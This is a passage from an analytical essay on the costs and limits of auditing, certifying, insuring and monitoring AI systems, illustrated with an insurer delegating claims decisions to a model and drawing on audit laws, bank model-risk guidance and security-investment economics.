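BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is an unusually complete price list for third-party assessment. BSI, a standards and certification company, charges €6,535 for an application covering up to ten sites, €2,390 a day to assess the supplier's quality management system, and €4,356 a day to assess the technical documentation, data and models, with a minimum of three days. The lowest annual management fee is €2,720. If assessing the quality system took five days and the documentation took three, the first year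 would cost about €34,000. The smallest companies get 20% off.

Preparing for the assessment can cost far more than the assessment itself. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) estimates that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS, a think tank that had studied the costs for the European Commission, also explained that the Act would add 17% to spending only on high-risk systems, which it assumed were a tenth of all AI systems, and only for companies that met none of the requirements already. It was correcting a claim that the 17% applied to all spending on AI. These estimates predate the final Act.

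Amendments published in July 2026 gave companies longer to prepare, moving the start of the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for others to 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission had warned that missing standards and delays in designating assessment bodies could significantly raise the cost of compliance. BSI said in its price list that it was still working towards designation.

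Audits of frontier AI developers have no comparable price list. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is an examination of one system over a few weeks or months. The next takes at least several months and includes internal records and staff interviews. The third lasts several years, and the highest is continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026 they thought only the lowest level was achievable immediately and the top two were not yet feasible. They also estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a sudden rise in demand might increase prices more than the number of good audits.

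Illinois has nevertheless made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's AI safety law and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty covers developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

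A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about the AI systems themselves can become misleading within days or weeks, and they also want automated monitoring and a fresh review after major changes. Our insurer would learn little about its claims from even a perfect Illinois audit. If its supplier built the claims model on a frontier developer's system, the audit would show whether that developer follows a law about catastrophic risks, which has no bearing on whether the model can distinguish a burst pipe from a slow leak.

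### What happened in New York

New York's law is the best test so far of compulsory audits, and the results are poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

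The published audits have problems too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no pass mark. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

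Many of the ratios are hard to interpret because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example had another 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 200 women. If it accepted them all, it selected 140 of 200. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

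Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there is too little real data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, often without a figure for how much came from the employer that published the audit.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to discover violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75%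 of them.

The price of an audit can hardly explain why so few employers published one. The fine is up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, so a $1,950 audit pays for itself if the chance of being fined that yearly maximum is above about 0.4%. Employers may have thought the chance was lower (Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote). They may also have feared that a bad result would help a rejected applicant sue them.

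### What a limited auditor should examine

Even an honest, well-paid auditor cannot understand everything a complex model does. One response is to allow only models simple enough to understand in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines when that restriction is worth the loss of accuracy, and what the auditor should look at when it isn't.

In their model, an agent builds a scoring function and a principal oversees it. The agent wants the most accurate predictions, *f*. The principal would prefer somewhat different scores, *f*ᴾ, perhaps because it cares about fairness between groups or about losses in a recession. The principal cannot take in the whole function, only a summary showing how the scores vary with a few chosen variables, *x*. (Technically, the summary is a linear regression of the scores on those variables.) It can insist on the coefficients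 in this summary, β, and the agent then does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out. The resulting score is

β·*x* + the agent's remainder.

The principal still loses something, because its disagreement with the agent, *f* − *f*ᴾ, may involve more than the chosen variables. If it allows only simple models, it controls the whole score but loses whatever part of its own ideal, *f*ᴾ, a simple model cannot express. Allowing the complex model is therefore better when

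min E[(*f* − *f*ᴾ − β·*x*)²] < min E[(*f*ᴾ − β·*x*)²],

where each side takes the β that makes it smallest. In words, the principal should allow a complex model if its disagreement with the agent is easier to describe simply than the right answer is. This will usually be true when the two sides want nearly the same thing, so a ban on complex models is then wasteful. A ban makes sense if the disagreement is large and hard to pin down, or if a simple model does almost as well.

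The left side of the condition also shows that an auditor should examine the variables that best describe the disagreement. Many tools for explaining AI models instead pick the variables that best describe the model's overall behaviour. Suppose our insurer's model uses two facts about each claim: whether it is large (50% of claims) and whether the claimant is a long-standing customer (30%). The supplier has handled size correctly but given too little weight to the cost of losing a loyal customer. If both facts affect the score equally strongly, size explains more of the variation because it divides the claims more evenly. An auditor who can examine only one variable and relies on such a tool will therefore check size and miss the problem, which lies entirely in how the model treats loyalty.

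Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit-card files with 518 variables each. In their test, the lender wanted to predict repayment, and the regulator also wanted minority applicants to get similar scores to other applicants. The auditor could examine five variables, and the lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Prediction error |
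|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, audited on the variables that best explain repayment | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audited on the variables that best predict minority status | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

Both audited models were more accurate than the simple one and had a smaller gap. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap, but its model was slightly less accurate than the general audit's. The score did not need to include anyone's race, but the researchers needed to estimate race from names and addresses to choose the variables.

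The result depends on knowing where the two sides disagree. It also assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy and so has no reason to restore the gap through unaudited variables. A supplier that wanted to favour itself might do that, which is a reason to keep part of the audit plan secret.

Blattner and colleagues also consider two sides that agree about every case but care about different mixes of cases. A flexible model can suit both because it can be right about each kind of case separately. Forcing the model to be simple creates a conflict between them. This analysis sets aside limited data. If the supplier has seen few claims like the insurer's, the model may still do badly on them, and the insurer should spend its money on testing the model on those claims instead of on explanations.

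The insurer and its supplier are likely to disagree over refusals, because a supplier that advertises lower payouts has a reason to let its model refuse too many claims. If the insurer can pay for only a few questions, it should have the auditor examine which features distinguish the claims that are most expensive for it to refuse, even if those features explain little of the model's overall behaviour.

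### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever hires it. Brundage and colleagues compare this danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This suggests leniency but doesn't prove it, because an employer whose tool failed could have fixed or dropped it before publishing anything.

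Brundage and colleagues list liability insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy as sources that could pay for audits instead of the audited company. They recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence about how well they work. Changing who pays would also solve only part of the problem. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to examine its next model, and may soften its criticism to get that permission. New York's enforcement department did not depend on employers for its fees, yet it missed nearly all the problems that the Comptroller's staff found. The cause seems to have been carelessness, which a different source of money would not fix.

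The auditor's access to data may therefore matter as much as who pays. Andrew Gadomski, whose firm sells bias audits, told SHRM that a supplier should not filter its own data for the auditor, because an auditor who accepts a spreadsheet cannot know whether it represents the real data. The insurer could let the supplier pay but insist on approving the auditor, having the auditor see unfiltered records, and receiving the full report. It could also have a second auditor repeat a small part of the work, as the Comptroller did.

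### Limits, documents and certificates

A supplier can limit what its system can do, for example by making the software hold any payment above $5,000 until a person at the insurer approves it. The supplier pays to build the limit, and the insurer bears the cost of the delays. The insurer can check the limit itself by submitting a few large test claims after each update and seeing whether the software holds them. Such a limit doesn't prevent small errors, however many there are, as the example of the purchasing agent's forty bad orders showed.

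Documentation relies more on trust. The supplier writes down how it trained and tested the model, what the model is for and how it controls changes. The insurer can use a false written statement in court, so the supplier has a reason to be accurate. But documents go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system's behaviour can change materially when a company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, even if the underlying model stays the same.

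A certificate is an outsider's confirmation that the supplier meets a standard. The supplier pays for it and recovers the cost from its customers, who each save the expense of checking the same things. A certificate can reasonably replace some of the insurer's own checks. For example, every customer needs the supplier to control who can alter the software, and one competent inspection can serve them all. Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security certification as mature, but assessment of risks specific to AI as far less developed.

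A certificate is a poor substitute for measuring errors on the insurer's own claims. Suppose the supplier has 20 customers of equal size, and the model gets 2% of claims wrong for 19 of them and 6% wrong for our insurer. An auditor who pooled all the claims would correctly report an error rate of 2.2%. The other 19 customers could safely rely on that figure, but our insurer would lose $3,000,000 a year instead of the $1,100,000 that a 2.2% error rate implies. Something similar may have happened in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found several employers' audits that apparently reported the same results for the same supplier's tools.

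### Warranties and accepted liability

Under a warranty, the supplier pays if the model's results are worse than promised. Suppose the supplier agrees to pay the insurer $500 for every wrong decision beyond 3% of claims. In the earlier example, the insurer saw a 10% chance that the model's error rate was 6% instead of 2%. At 6%, the model would cost $3,050,000 a year and the supplier would pay back $1,500,000. Even then, the net cost of $1,550,000 would be less than the $1,950,000 for human handlers, so the insurer could choose the model without testing it first.

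The insurer can also learn about the error rate from whether the supplier offers a warranty and how much it charges. A supplier that knows its error rate is 2% expects to pay nothing, so it can charge little. One that knows the rate is 6% would owe $1.5 million, thirty times its yearly fees of $50,000, so it would refuse or charge a great deal. If the supplier knows no more than the insurer, it has to charge at least the average payout of $150,000 a year, so the insurer is protected against a bad year but saves nothing on average.

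The warranty works only if the supplier really has to pay. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the bad model costs the insurer $3,000,000 instead of $3,050,000. A supplier with a bad model can then offer the warranty almost as cheaply as one with a good model, so the insurer would again have a reason to test before buying.

Measurement is another weak point. A sample of 1,500 claims measures a 3% error rate only to within about 0.9 percentage points, and at $500 an error that margin is worth about $430,000 in compensation. The two sides should agree beforehand on the sample, who judges it and what counts as an error. They should also count errors before the insurer's review. Otherwise, each mistake the insurer's reviewers caught would reduce its compensation, and it would have less reason to review.

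A supplier can also accept liability for claims by third parties, such as customers whom the model treated unfairly, but the buyer should not assume that it has. Evelyn McMullen, an analyst at Nucleus Research, told SHRM that liability for biased employment decisions ultimately falls on employers, not on the companies that sell them the software. A contract can require the supplier to reimburse the employer, but the employer still has to answer the claim before collecting from the supplier.

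### Insurance, and what it now excludes

A small supplier could not honour many such warranties at once. If it had 40 customers like our insurer and one faulty update raised the error rate to 6% for all of them, it would owe $60,000,000 for the year while collecting $2,000,000 in fees. It could buy liability insurance, though its customers would eventually pay the premium. The underwriter of that policy would then have its own money at risk and a reason to inspect the model before setting a price. This is why Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be natural buyers of AI audits.

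Until recently, many insurance policies covered AI losses without mentioning AI. The law firm Fenwick gives the example of technology companies' errors-and-omissions policies, which could cover liability for software failures. It reports that insurers are now defining their coverage, sometimes explicitly including AI but more often excluding it.

In January 2026, an organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). The definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", as quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A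 claims model that writes letters to customers would probably count, but one that only produces a score might not.

By July, insurers were moving "very quickly" to limit their exposure and were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use the forms, according to a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers have gone beyond the forms with "absolute" exclusions, which Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes as removing all cover if the use or development of AI is involved. These reports come mostly from lawyers who advise on such policies, and they do not show how many policies contain an exclusion or how often insurers have used one to refuse a claim.

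CG 40 47 should matter less to our insurer than its broad wording suggests. A wrong claims decision usually causes a financial loss, not an injury or property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered it anyway. The supplier's errors-and-omissions policy matters more, because an absolute exclusion there could leave only the supplier's own assets to back the warranty. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption caused by AI, and that directors' liability insurance may apply if a company has overstated what its AI can do.

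Before paying extra for a warranty, the insurer should therefore read the supplier's insurance policy to check whether it covers financial losses from automated decisions, what it excludes and how much it would pay in total for a fault that affected every customer at once. If the policy paid at most $10,000,000 and all 40 customers claimed equal amounts, the insurer would receive $250,000 of the $1,500,000 it was owed, plus a share of whatever the supplier had left.

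## Setting the total budget and the loss to accept

Once the insurer has decided what to test, review and sample, it can add up what a year of delegating to the model costs.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Validation on 1,500 claims | $60,000 |
| Review of the 20,000 riskiest claims | $160,000 |
| Checks on 1,000 unreviewed claims | $40,000 |
| Residual loss from 880 escaped errors | $440,000 |
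| **Agency costs** | **$700,000** |
| Running the model | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$750,000** |

In this example, the insurer buys no warranty, so it has no separate bonding cost, though the supplier's price may include some. Human handlers would cost $1,950,000. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because nobody checks their work, but even if a free check removed all their mistakes, they would still cost $1,200,000.

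The insurer knows its monitoring costs from invoices, but it has to estimate its residual loss. It estimates from its yearly sample that the loss on unreviewed claims is between about $100,000 and $500,000, so the residual loss could be anywhere from $240,000 to $640,000, even if reviewers catch exactly 80% of the errors they see. These figures are also for a year without a new fault. A $110,000 fault once every five years would add an average of $22,000 a year.

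### Where the next dollar should go

The rule of spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar of loss applies separately to each kind of monitoring. A high average return on the money already spent doesn't show that spending more is worthwhile. Reviewing the flagged claims costs $160,000 and saves $560,000, or $3.50 for every dollar spent. If a manager doubled the review budget because of that average, reviewers would start on the low-risk claims, and the second $160,000 would prevent only $60,000 of loss, or about 38 cents per dollar.

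| Illustrative yearly figures | Monitoring | Loss from errors | Deciding the claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no monitoring | $0 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Model, riskiest claims reviewed | $260,000 | $440,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| Model, every claim reviewed | $900,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Human handlers | $0 | $750,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,950,000 |

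Reviewing every claim leaves the smallest loss, but it costs more in total than not monitoring the model at all.

The same rule can justify spending more. In an earlier example, a second check of the flagged claims by software cost about $9,400 and saved $56,000, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between its misses and the reviewers'. Adding this check would bring the insurer's total down to about $703,000. If such a check is available, part of the $440,000 isn't residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's strict sense, because the insurer could have prevented it cheaply.

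Validation and sampling are harder to judge this way because they don't correct errors in the claims customers are waiting on. In a year without a fault, the $40,000 sample saves almost nothing. But a fault that affected an extra 5% of unreviewed claims would cost $2,000,000 if it ran for a year, and about $110,000 if monthly checks exposed it. The sample therefore pays for itself if it cuts short one such fault every 47 years.

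The $60,000 for validation is more doubtful, since a $16,000 test would have worked almost as well for choosing between the model and the handlers. The larger test makes sense only if the insurer also uses it for something else, such as learning which claims deserve review. A good risk score is worth up to $400,000 a year, so that second use could easily justify the extra cost in the first year. The account assumes the full test is repeated every year, which would be harder to justify.

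### What makes up the remaining loss

The insurer could remove $240,000 of the $440,000 loss by reviewing the 80,000 low-risk claims, but those reviews would cost $640,000. The other $200,000 comes from 400 errors that reviewers would miss even if they checked every claim. Of these errors, 280 are among the flagged claims, which they have already reviewed, and 120 are among the low-risk claims.

If reviews cost less, it would be worth removing more of the $240,000 loss. Reviewing a low-risk claim saves $3 on average, so the insurer should review all low-risk claims if an equally good review costs less than $3. Cheaper reviews would not catch the 400 errors that reviewers miss. The insurer needs a different kind of check to find those, such as one that looks up information missing from the file.

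The account may also miss some errors, because the insurer measures its error rate with expert checks and experts can be wrong. If they recognise only nine errors in ten, a measured total of 2,000 means that the model makes about 2,222. The extra 222 would cost $111,000 a year, and having the same experts check more decisions would not reveal them.

The insurer has four ways of dealing with the loss that remains.

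**Accepting the loss** makes sense when preventing the errors would cost more than the errors do. The insurer should record the $3 figure with the decision, so that somebody reconsiders it when checking gets cheaper. Accepting losses from undetected errors is riskier, because the insurer can only estimate the number of those errors from planted errors and expert judgement.

Insurance makes little sense for small losses that happen every year. If an underwriter added 30% for its costs and profit, the insurer would pay $312,000 to cover an average loss of $240,000. Cover is more useful against a rare fault that the insurer could not easily afford, provided the policy covers it.

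**Narrowing what the model may decide** avoids some of its errors without anyone having to find them. If the 100 mistakes that cost $6,200 each all occur among 2,000 large claims, the model gets 5% of those claims wrong, and the expected loss is $310 per large claim.

| Who decides a large claim | Cost of decision and review | Expected loss | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with reviewers who catch 80% of errors | $8.50 | $62 | $70.50 |
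| Model, with reviewers who catch 30% of errors | $8.50 | $217 | $225.50 |
| Human handler, wrong on 1.5% of claims | $12 | $93 | $105 |

The model should keep the claims if reviewers catch more than about 69% of these mistakes. Below that rate, the handlers are cheaper. At a catch rate of 30%, giving them all 2,000 claims would save about $241,000 a year.

Stopping delegation would be worthwhile if the total rose above the handlers' $1,950,000. If monitoring and running costs stayed the same, this would happen once the residual loss passed $1,640,000, nearly four times its present level. The insurer can stop quickly only if it still has enough people who know how to decide claims.

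### Is there a ceiling on sensible spending?

Finding the best budget requires knowing how much loss each extra dollar prevents, which organisations rarely know in advance. Research on computer security seems to offer a simple upper limit. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, it proves that the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without the extra protection. The best amount is often much less, and for the simplest curves in one family it is at most 25%.

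Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, later proved the limit for a wider class of curves. Let *R*(*z*) be the expected loss that remains after the firm spends *z* on protection. The firm wants to minimise *z* + *R*(*z*), so at the best budget, *z**, the next dollar reduces the loss by one dollar, which is a share 1/*R*(*z**) of the remaining loss.

Now assume that no dollar removes a larger *percentage* of the remaining loss than the dollars before it. Every earlier dollar then removed at least that share, so the loss at the start must have been at least

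*R*(0) ≥ *R*(*z**) × exp(*z**/*R*(*z**)).

Writing *y* for *z**/*R*(*z**) and rearranging gives

*z**/*R*(0) ≤ *y* × exp(−*y*).

The right-hand side is at most 1/e, which it reaches when *y* is 1. A firm at this limit therefore spends exactly as much on protection as it still expects to lose.

Lelarge shows that the percentage assumption is reasonable when a firm can buy several independent protections. If each one stops a fixed share of the attacks that get past the others, and the firm buys the best value first, the percentage removed per dollar can only fall as spending rises. Lijo's search curve, in which an error is equally likely to turn up in any minute, also meets the assumption. On that curve, the insurer did best by spending about $9.70 on a flagged claim with an expected loss of $35 (28%) and $3.50 on an average claim with an expected loss of $10 (35%). Both percentages are within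 the limit.

The 37% limit fails for other curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, yet the best spending on them can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to almost 100%. The extreme cases are nearly straight lines. Each dollar removes almost as much loss as the one before, so a firm that has reason to spend the first dollar has reason to keep spending until almost no loss remains. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends the model to managers but notes that the limit doesn't always hold.

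The insurer's standard review produces such a straight line. Each review costs $8 and catches 80% of errors, and the insurer can't buy a small fraction of one. Suppose the insurer had no risk score and the model got 3% of claims wrong. The expected loss would be $1,500,000, and reviewing every claim would cost $800,000, or 53% of it. The reviews would prevent $1,200,000 of loss, for a net gain of $400,000. If the insurer limited its spending to a third of the expected loss, it could review only 62,500 claims and would gain $250,000, so following the rule would cost it $150,000 a year. For reviews like these, the catch rate sets the limit on spending, since spending more than 80% of the expected loss to prevent 80% of it is never worthwhile.

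Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm faces a single threat, cares only about its average loss, and already has some protection in place, so it has no new fixed costs. They exclude catastrophic losses, which a firm would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid, and their attacker doesn't react to the firm's defences. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker chooses a strategy too, and the defender's best level of spending can be as high as the whole potential loss from a breach. The insurer's honest customers won't react in this way, but organised fraudsters might.

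Darapaneni and colleagues nevertheless apply the result to AI agents. They recommend spending no more than a third of the expected harm from the agent's actions on reviewers, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping, and describe a larger budget as over-insuring. They call the assumptions behind the limit "broad", but they don't show that oversight of an agent meets them, and nobody has measured the expected harm. The one-third figure is therefore more useful as a prompt to ask questions than as a limit. A larger budget may be wasteful, or the organisation may have found a check that stays effective as it is used more.

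The insurer spends $260,000 on monitoring against an expected loss of $1,000,000, or 26%, which is within the 37% limit. Spending the same amount on reviewing claims at random would also be within the limit, but at the break-even error rate it would save the insurer nothing overall. The limit applies to the loss before monitoring. If a finance director applied it to the $440,000 that remains afterward, the monitoring budget would fall by more than a third, to about $163,000, and losses would probably rise.

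On some of Gordon and Loeb's curves, the most vulnerable data are so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on them and concentrate on data with a middling risk. They conclude that the firm should base its spending on "the reduction in expected loss with the investment", not on how large the loss is to begin with. Similarly, if the insurer's model gets more than about 11% of some kind of claim wrong, then even with review it costs more than a handler who gets 1.5% wrong. The insurer should give those claims to handlers instead of paying to check the model's decisions.

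### How American banks decide

Bank regulators have had to say how much checking a model deserves without being able to calculate the answer for each bank. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes the 2011 document, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a booklet for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

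The new guidance, SR 26-2, is looser than the 2011 guidance. Examiners had long treated the older text as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The agencies now state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or adopts unsafe practices because it manages its models poorly. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

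Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank should oversee a model depends largely on the model's *materiality*, which combines its exposure and its purpose. *Exposure* is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others, so a model can be material even if it affects little money directly. The bank also considers inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and the weaknesses in its data.

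If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant more rigorous testing and oversight. The agencies also want banks to assess their models together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can use the model with limits or closer monitoring.

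SR 26-2 does not cover insurers, but ours could sort its models the same way. A model that decides 100,000 claims is clearly material, while one that predicts Monday's call volume probably isn't, unless the insurer starts using its forecasts to decide how many claims reviewers to employ.

Sorting models by materiality is cheap, and it keeps staff from spending months testing a call forecast. But materiality reflects how much is at stake, while the value of a check depends on how much loss it prevents, so a bank that divided its budget by materiality alone could spend the most where its checks work worst. The large claims in the earlier example would rank as highly material, but if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in them, the insurer would do better to give the claims to handlers than to add more of the same reviews.

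The agencies write that even with sound practices and rigorous validation, "material model risk can remain". They advise users to understand a model's limitations, keep monitoring it, periodically review whether it is still relevant, and supplement its output with other analysis. They give no figure for how much remaining risk is too much.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. A bank should use its general risk management to guide how it controls the excluded systems. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. If the same division were applied to claims handling, a model that only scores claims would be covered, but an agent that reads the file and writes to the claimant would not. The exclusion is understandable,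 but it leaves banks with the least specific guidance on the systems that are hardest to test.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

SR 26-2 deals with a bank's own financial risks. Rules meant to protect other people tend to require more than minimizing total cost would, but how much more varies from rule to rule.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The courts have held that an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, but it quotes a judgment that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost". Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 public inquiry. A measure may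 cost up to three times its benefit when the risk is to workers, twice when the risk to the public is low, and ten times when the risk to the public is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, but has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year. Over the plant's 25-year life, removing the risk would prevent an average of about £9,300 of harm. Multiplied by a factor of ten, this means the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove it. HSE doesn't let a company use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or avoid a legal duty. If the costs appear disproportionate, the company usually has to show that this conclusion holds when its assumptions change.

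This test doesn't apply to the insurer, whose losses are financial, but its figures show how much the result depends on the factor. Reviewing a low-risk claim costs $8 and saves $3, a ratio of about 2.7. The insurer could leave those claims unreviewed with a factor of two, but a factor of three would require it to review all 80,000, raising its total cost from $750,000 to $1,150,000.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the British idea to a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare three methods. An inspector examines every image for £350, the model decides alone, or the model sends the image to an inspector when it suspects one of the two most serious defects. For a sound weld, the average costs are £350 for the inspector, £93 for the model and £44 for the combination. For a defective weld, the inspector is cheapest,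 because the model sometimes passes a defect that later causes a failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the combination is best overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. (The comparison favours the inspector, whom they assume never makes a mistake.)

They also calculate the most that further testing of the model could be worth. In the original test, the model recognised all 60 welds with lack of penetration, a serious defect. But 60 successes can't rule out an occasional miss, and a miss could cost tens of thousands of pounds. For 100 images of welds with this defect, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no result was expected to change the choice of method.

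Di Francesco and colleagues treat the risk as low enough once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is the insurer's dollar-for-dollar rule. It is less strict than HSE's test, which requires a company to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that used their method to satisfy HSE would still have to choose and defend a factor by which the cost must exceed the benefit before it could stop.

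The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. If suppliers can't eliminate a risk, they must control it where appropriate. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article covers only risks that a supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing information. But it doesn't mention cost or set a level of acceptable risk, so a supplier could read it as requiring another year of work for a tiny improvement.

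*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the European Commission's original approach to acceptable risk as unworkable, on similar grounds. It supported amendments that would add reasonableness, costs and benefits, and more guidance from regulators. The final article includes reasonableness in deciding which risks count, but suppliers must still work out how much spending is enough.

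*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, argues that making a system follow human values as closely as possible doesn't settle whether people should accept the errors it still makes. It proposes that the remaining risk of harm must be limited and justified, and that people must be able to reassess it. The insurer's account helps justify the risk, but an average loss of $440,000 doesn't limit what a single fault could cost. To limit that cost, the insurer needs a cap on payments or a rule for stopping the model.

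Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly set thresholds instead for what a model can do, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, and require more protection once a model reaches one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that these developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for, and that methods for judging whether the overall risk is acceptable remain underdeveloped. Judging overall risk is difficult partly because it means adding up harms as different as financial theft, physical injury and loss of trust, a problem the insurer avoids only because it has put a price on every error.

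### What it costs to stop

A threshold matters only if the organisation is willing to stop when a system crosses it, and stopping is expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. The company used the time to strengthen its systems and test them against attacks.

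A pause of this kind is a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's broad sense, but most of the cost would never appear in a monitoring budget because it consists of delayed products and idle staff and equipment. A company that recorded only its spending on monitoring software and safety staff would understate the total cost of monitoring.

OpenAI has published a rare figure for the day-to-day cost of monitoring its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the extra cost. This figure doesn't show what other organisations should spend. The insurer spends more than five times as much on monitoring its model as on running it, because a decision costs 50 cents and a mistake costs $500. The 20% also isn't comparable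 with Gordon and Loeb's 37%, which is a share of expected losses, not of computing costs.

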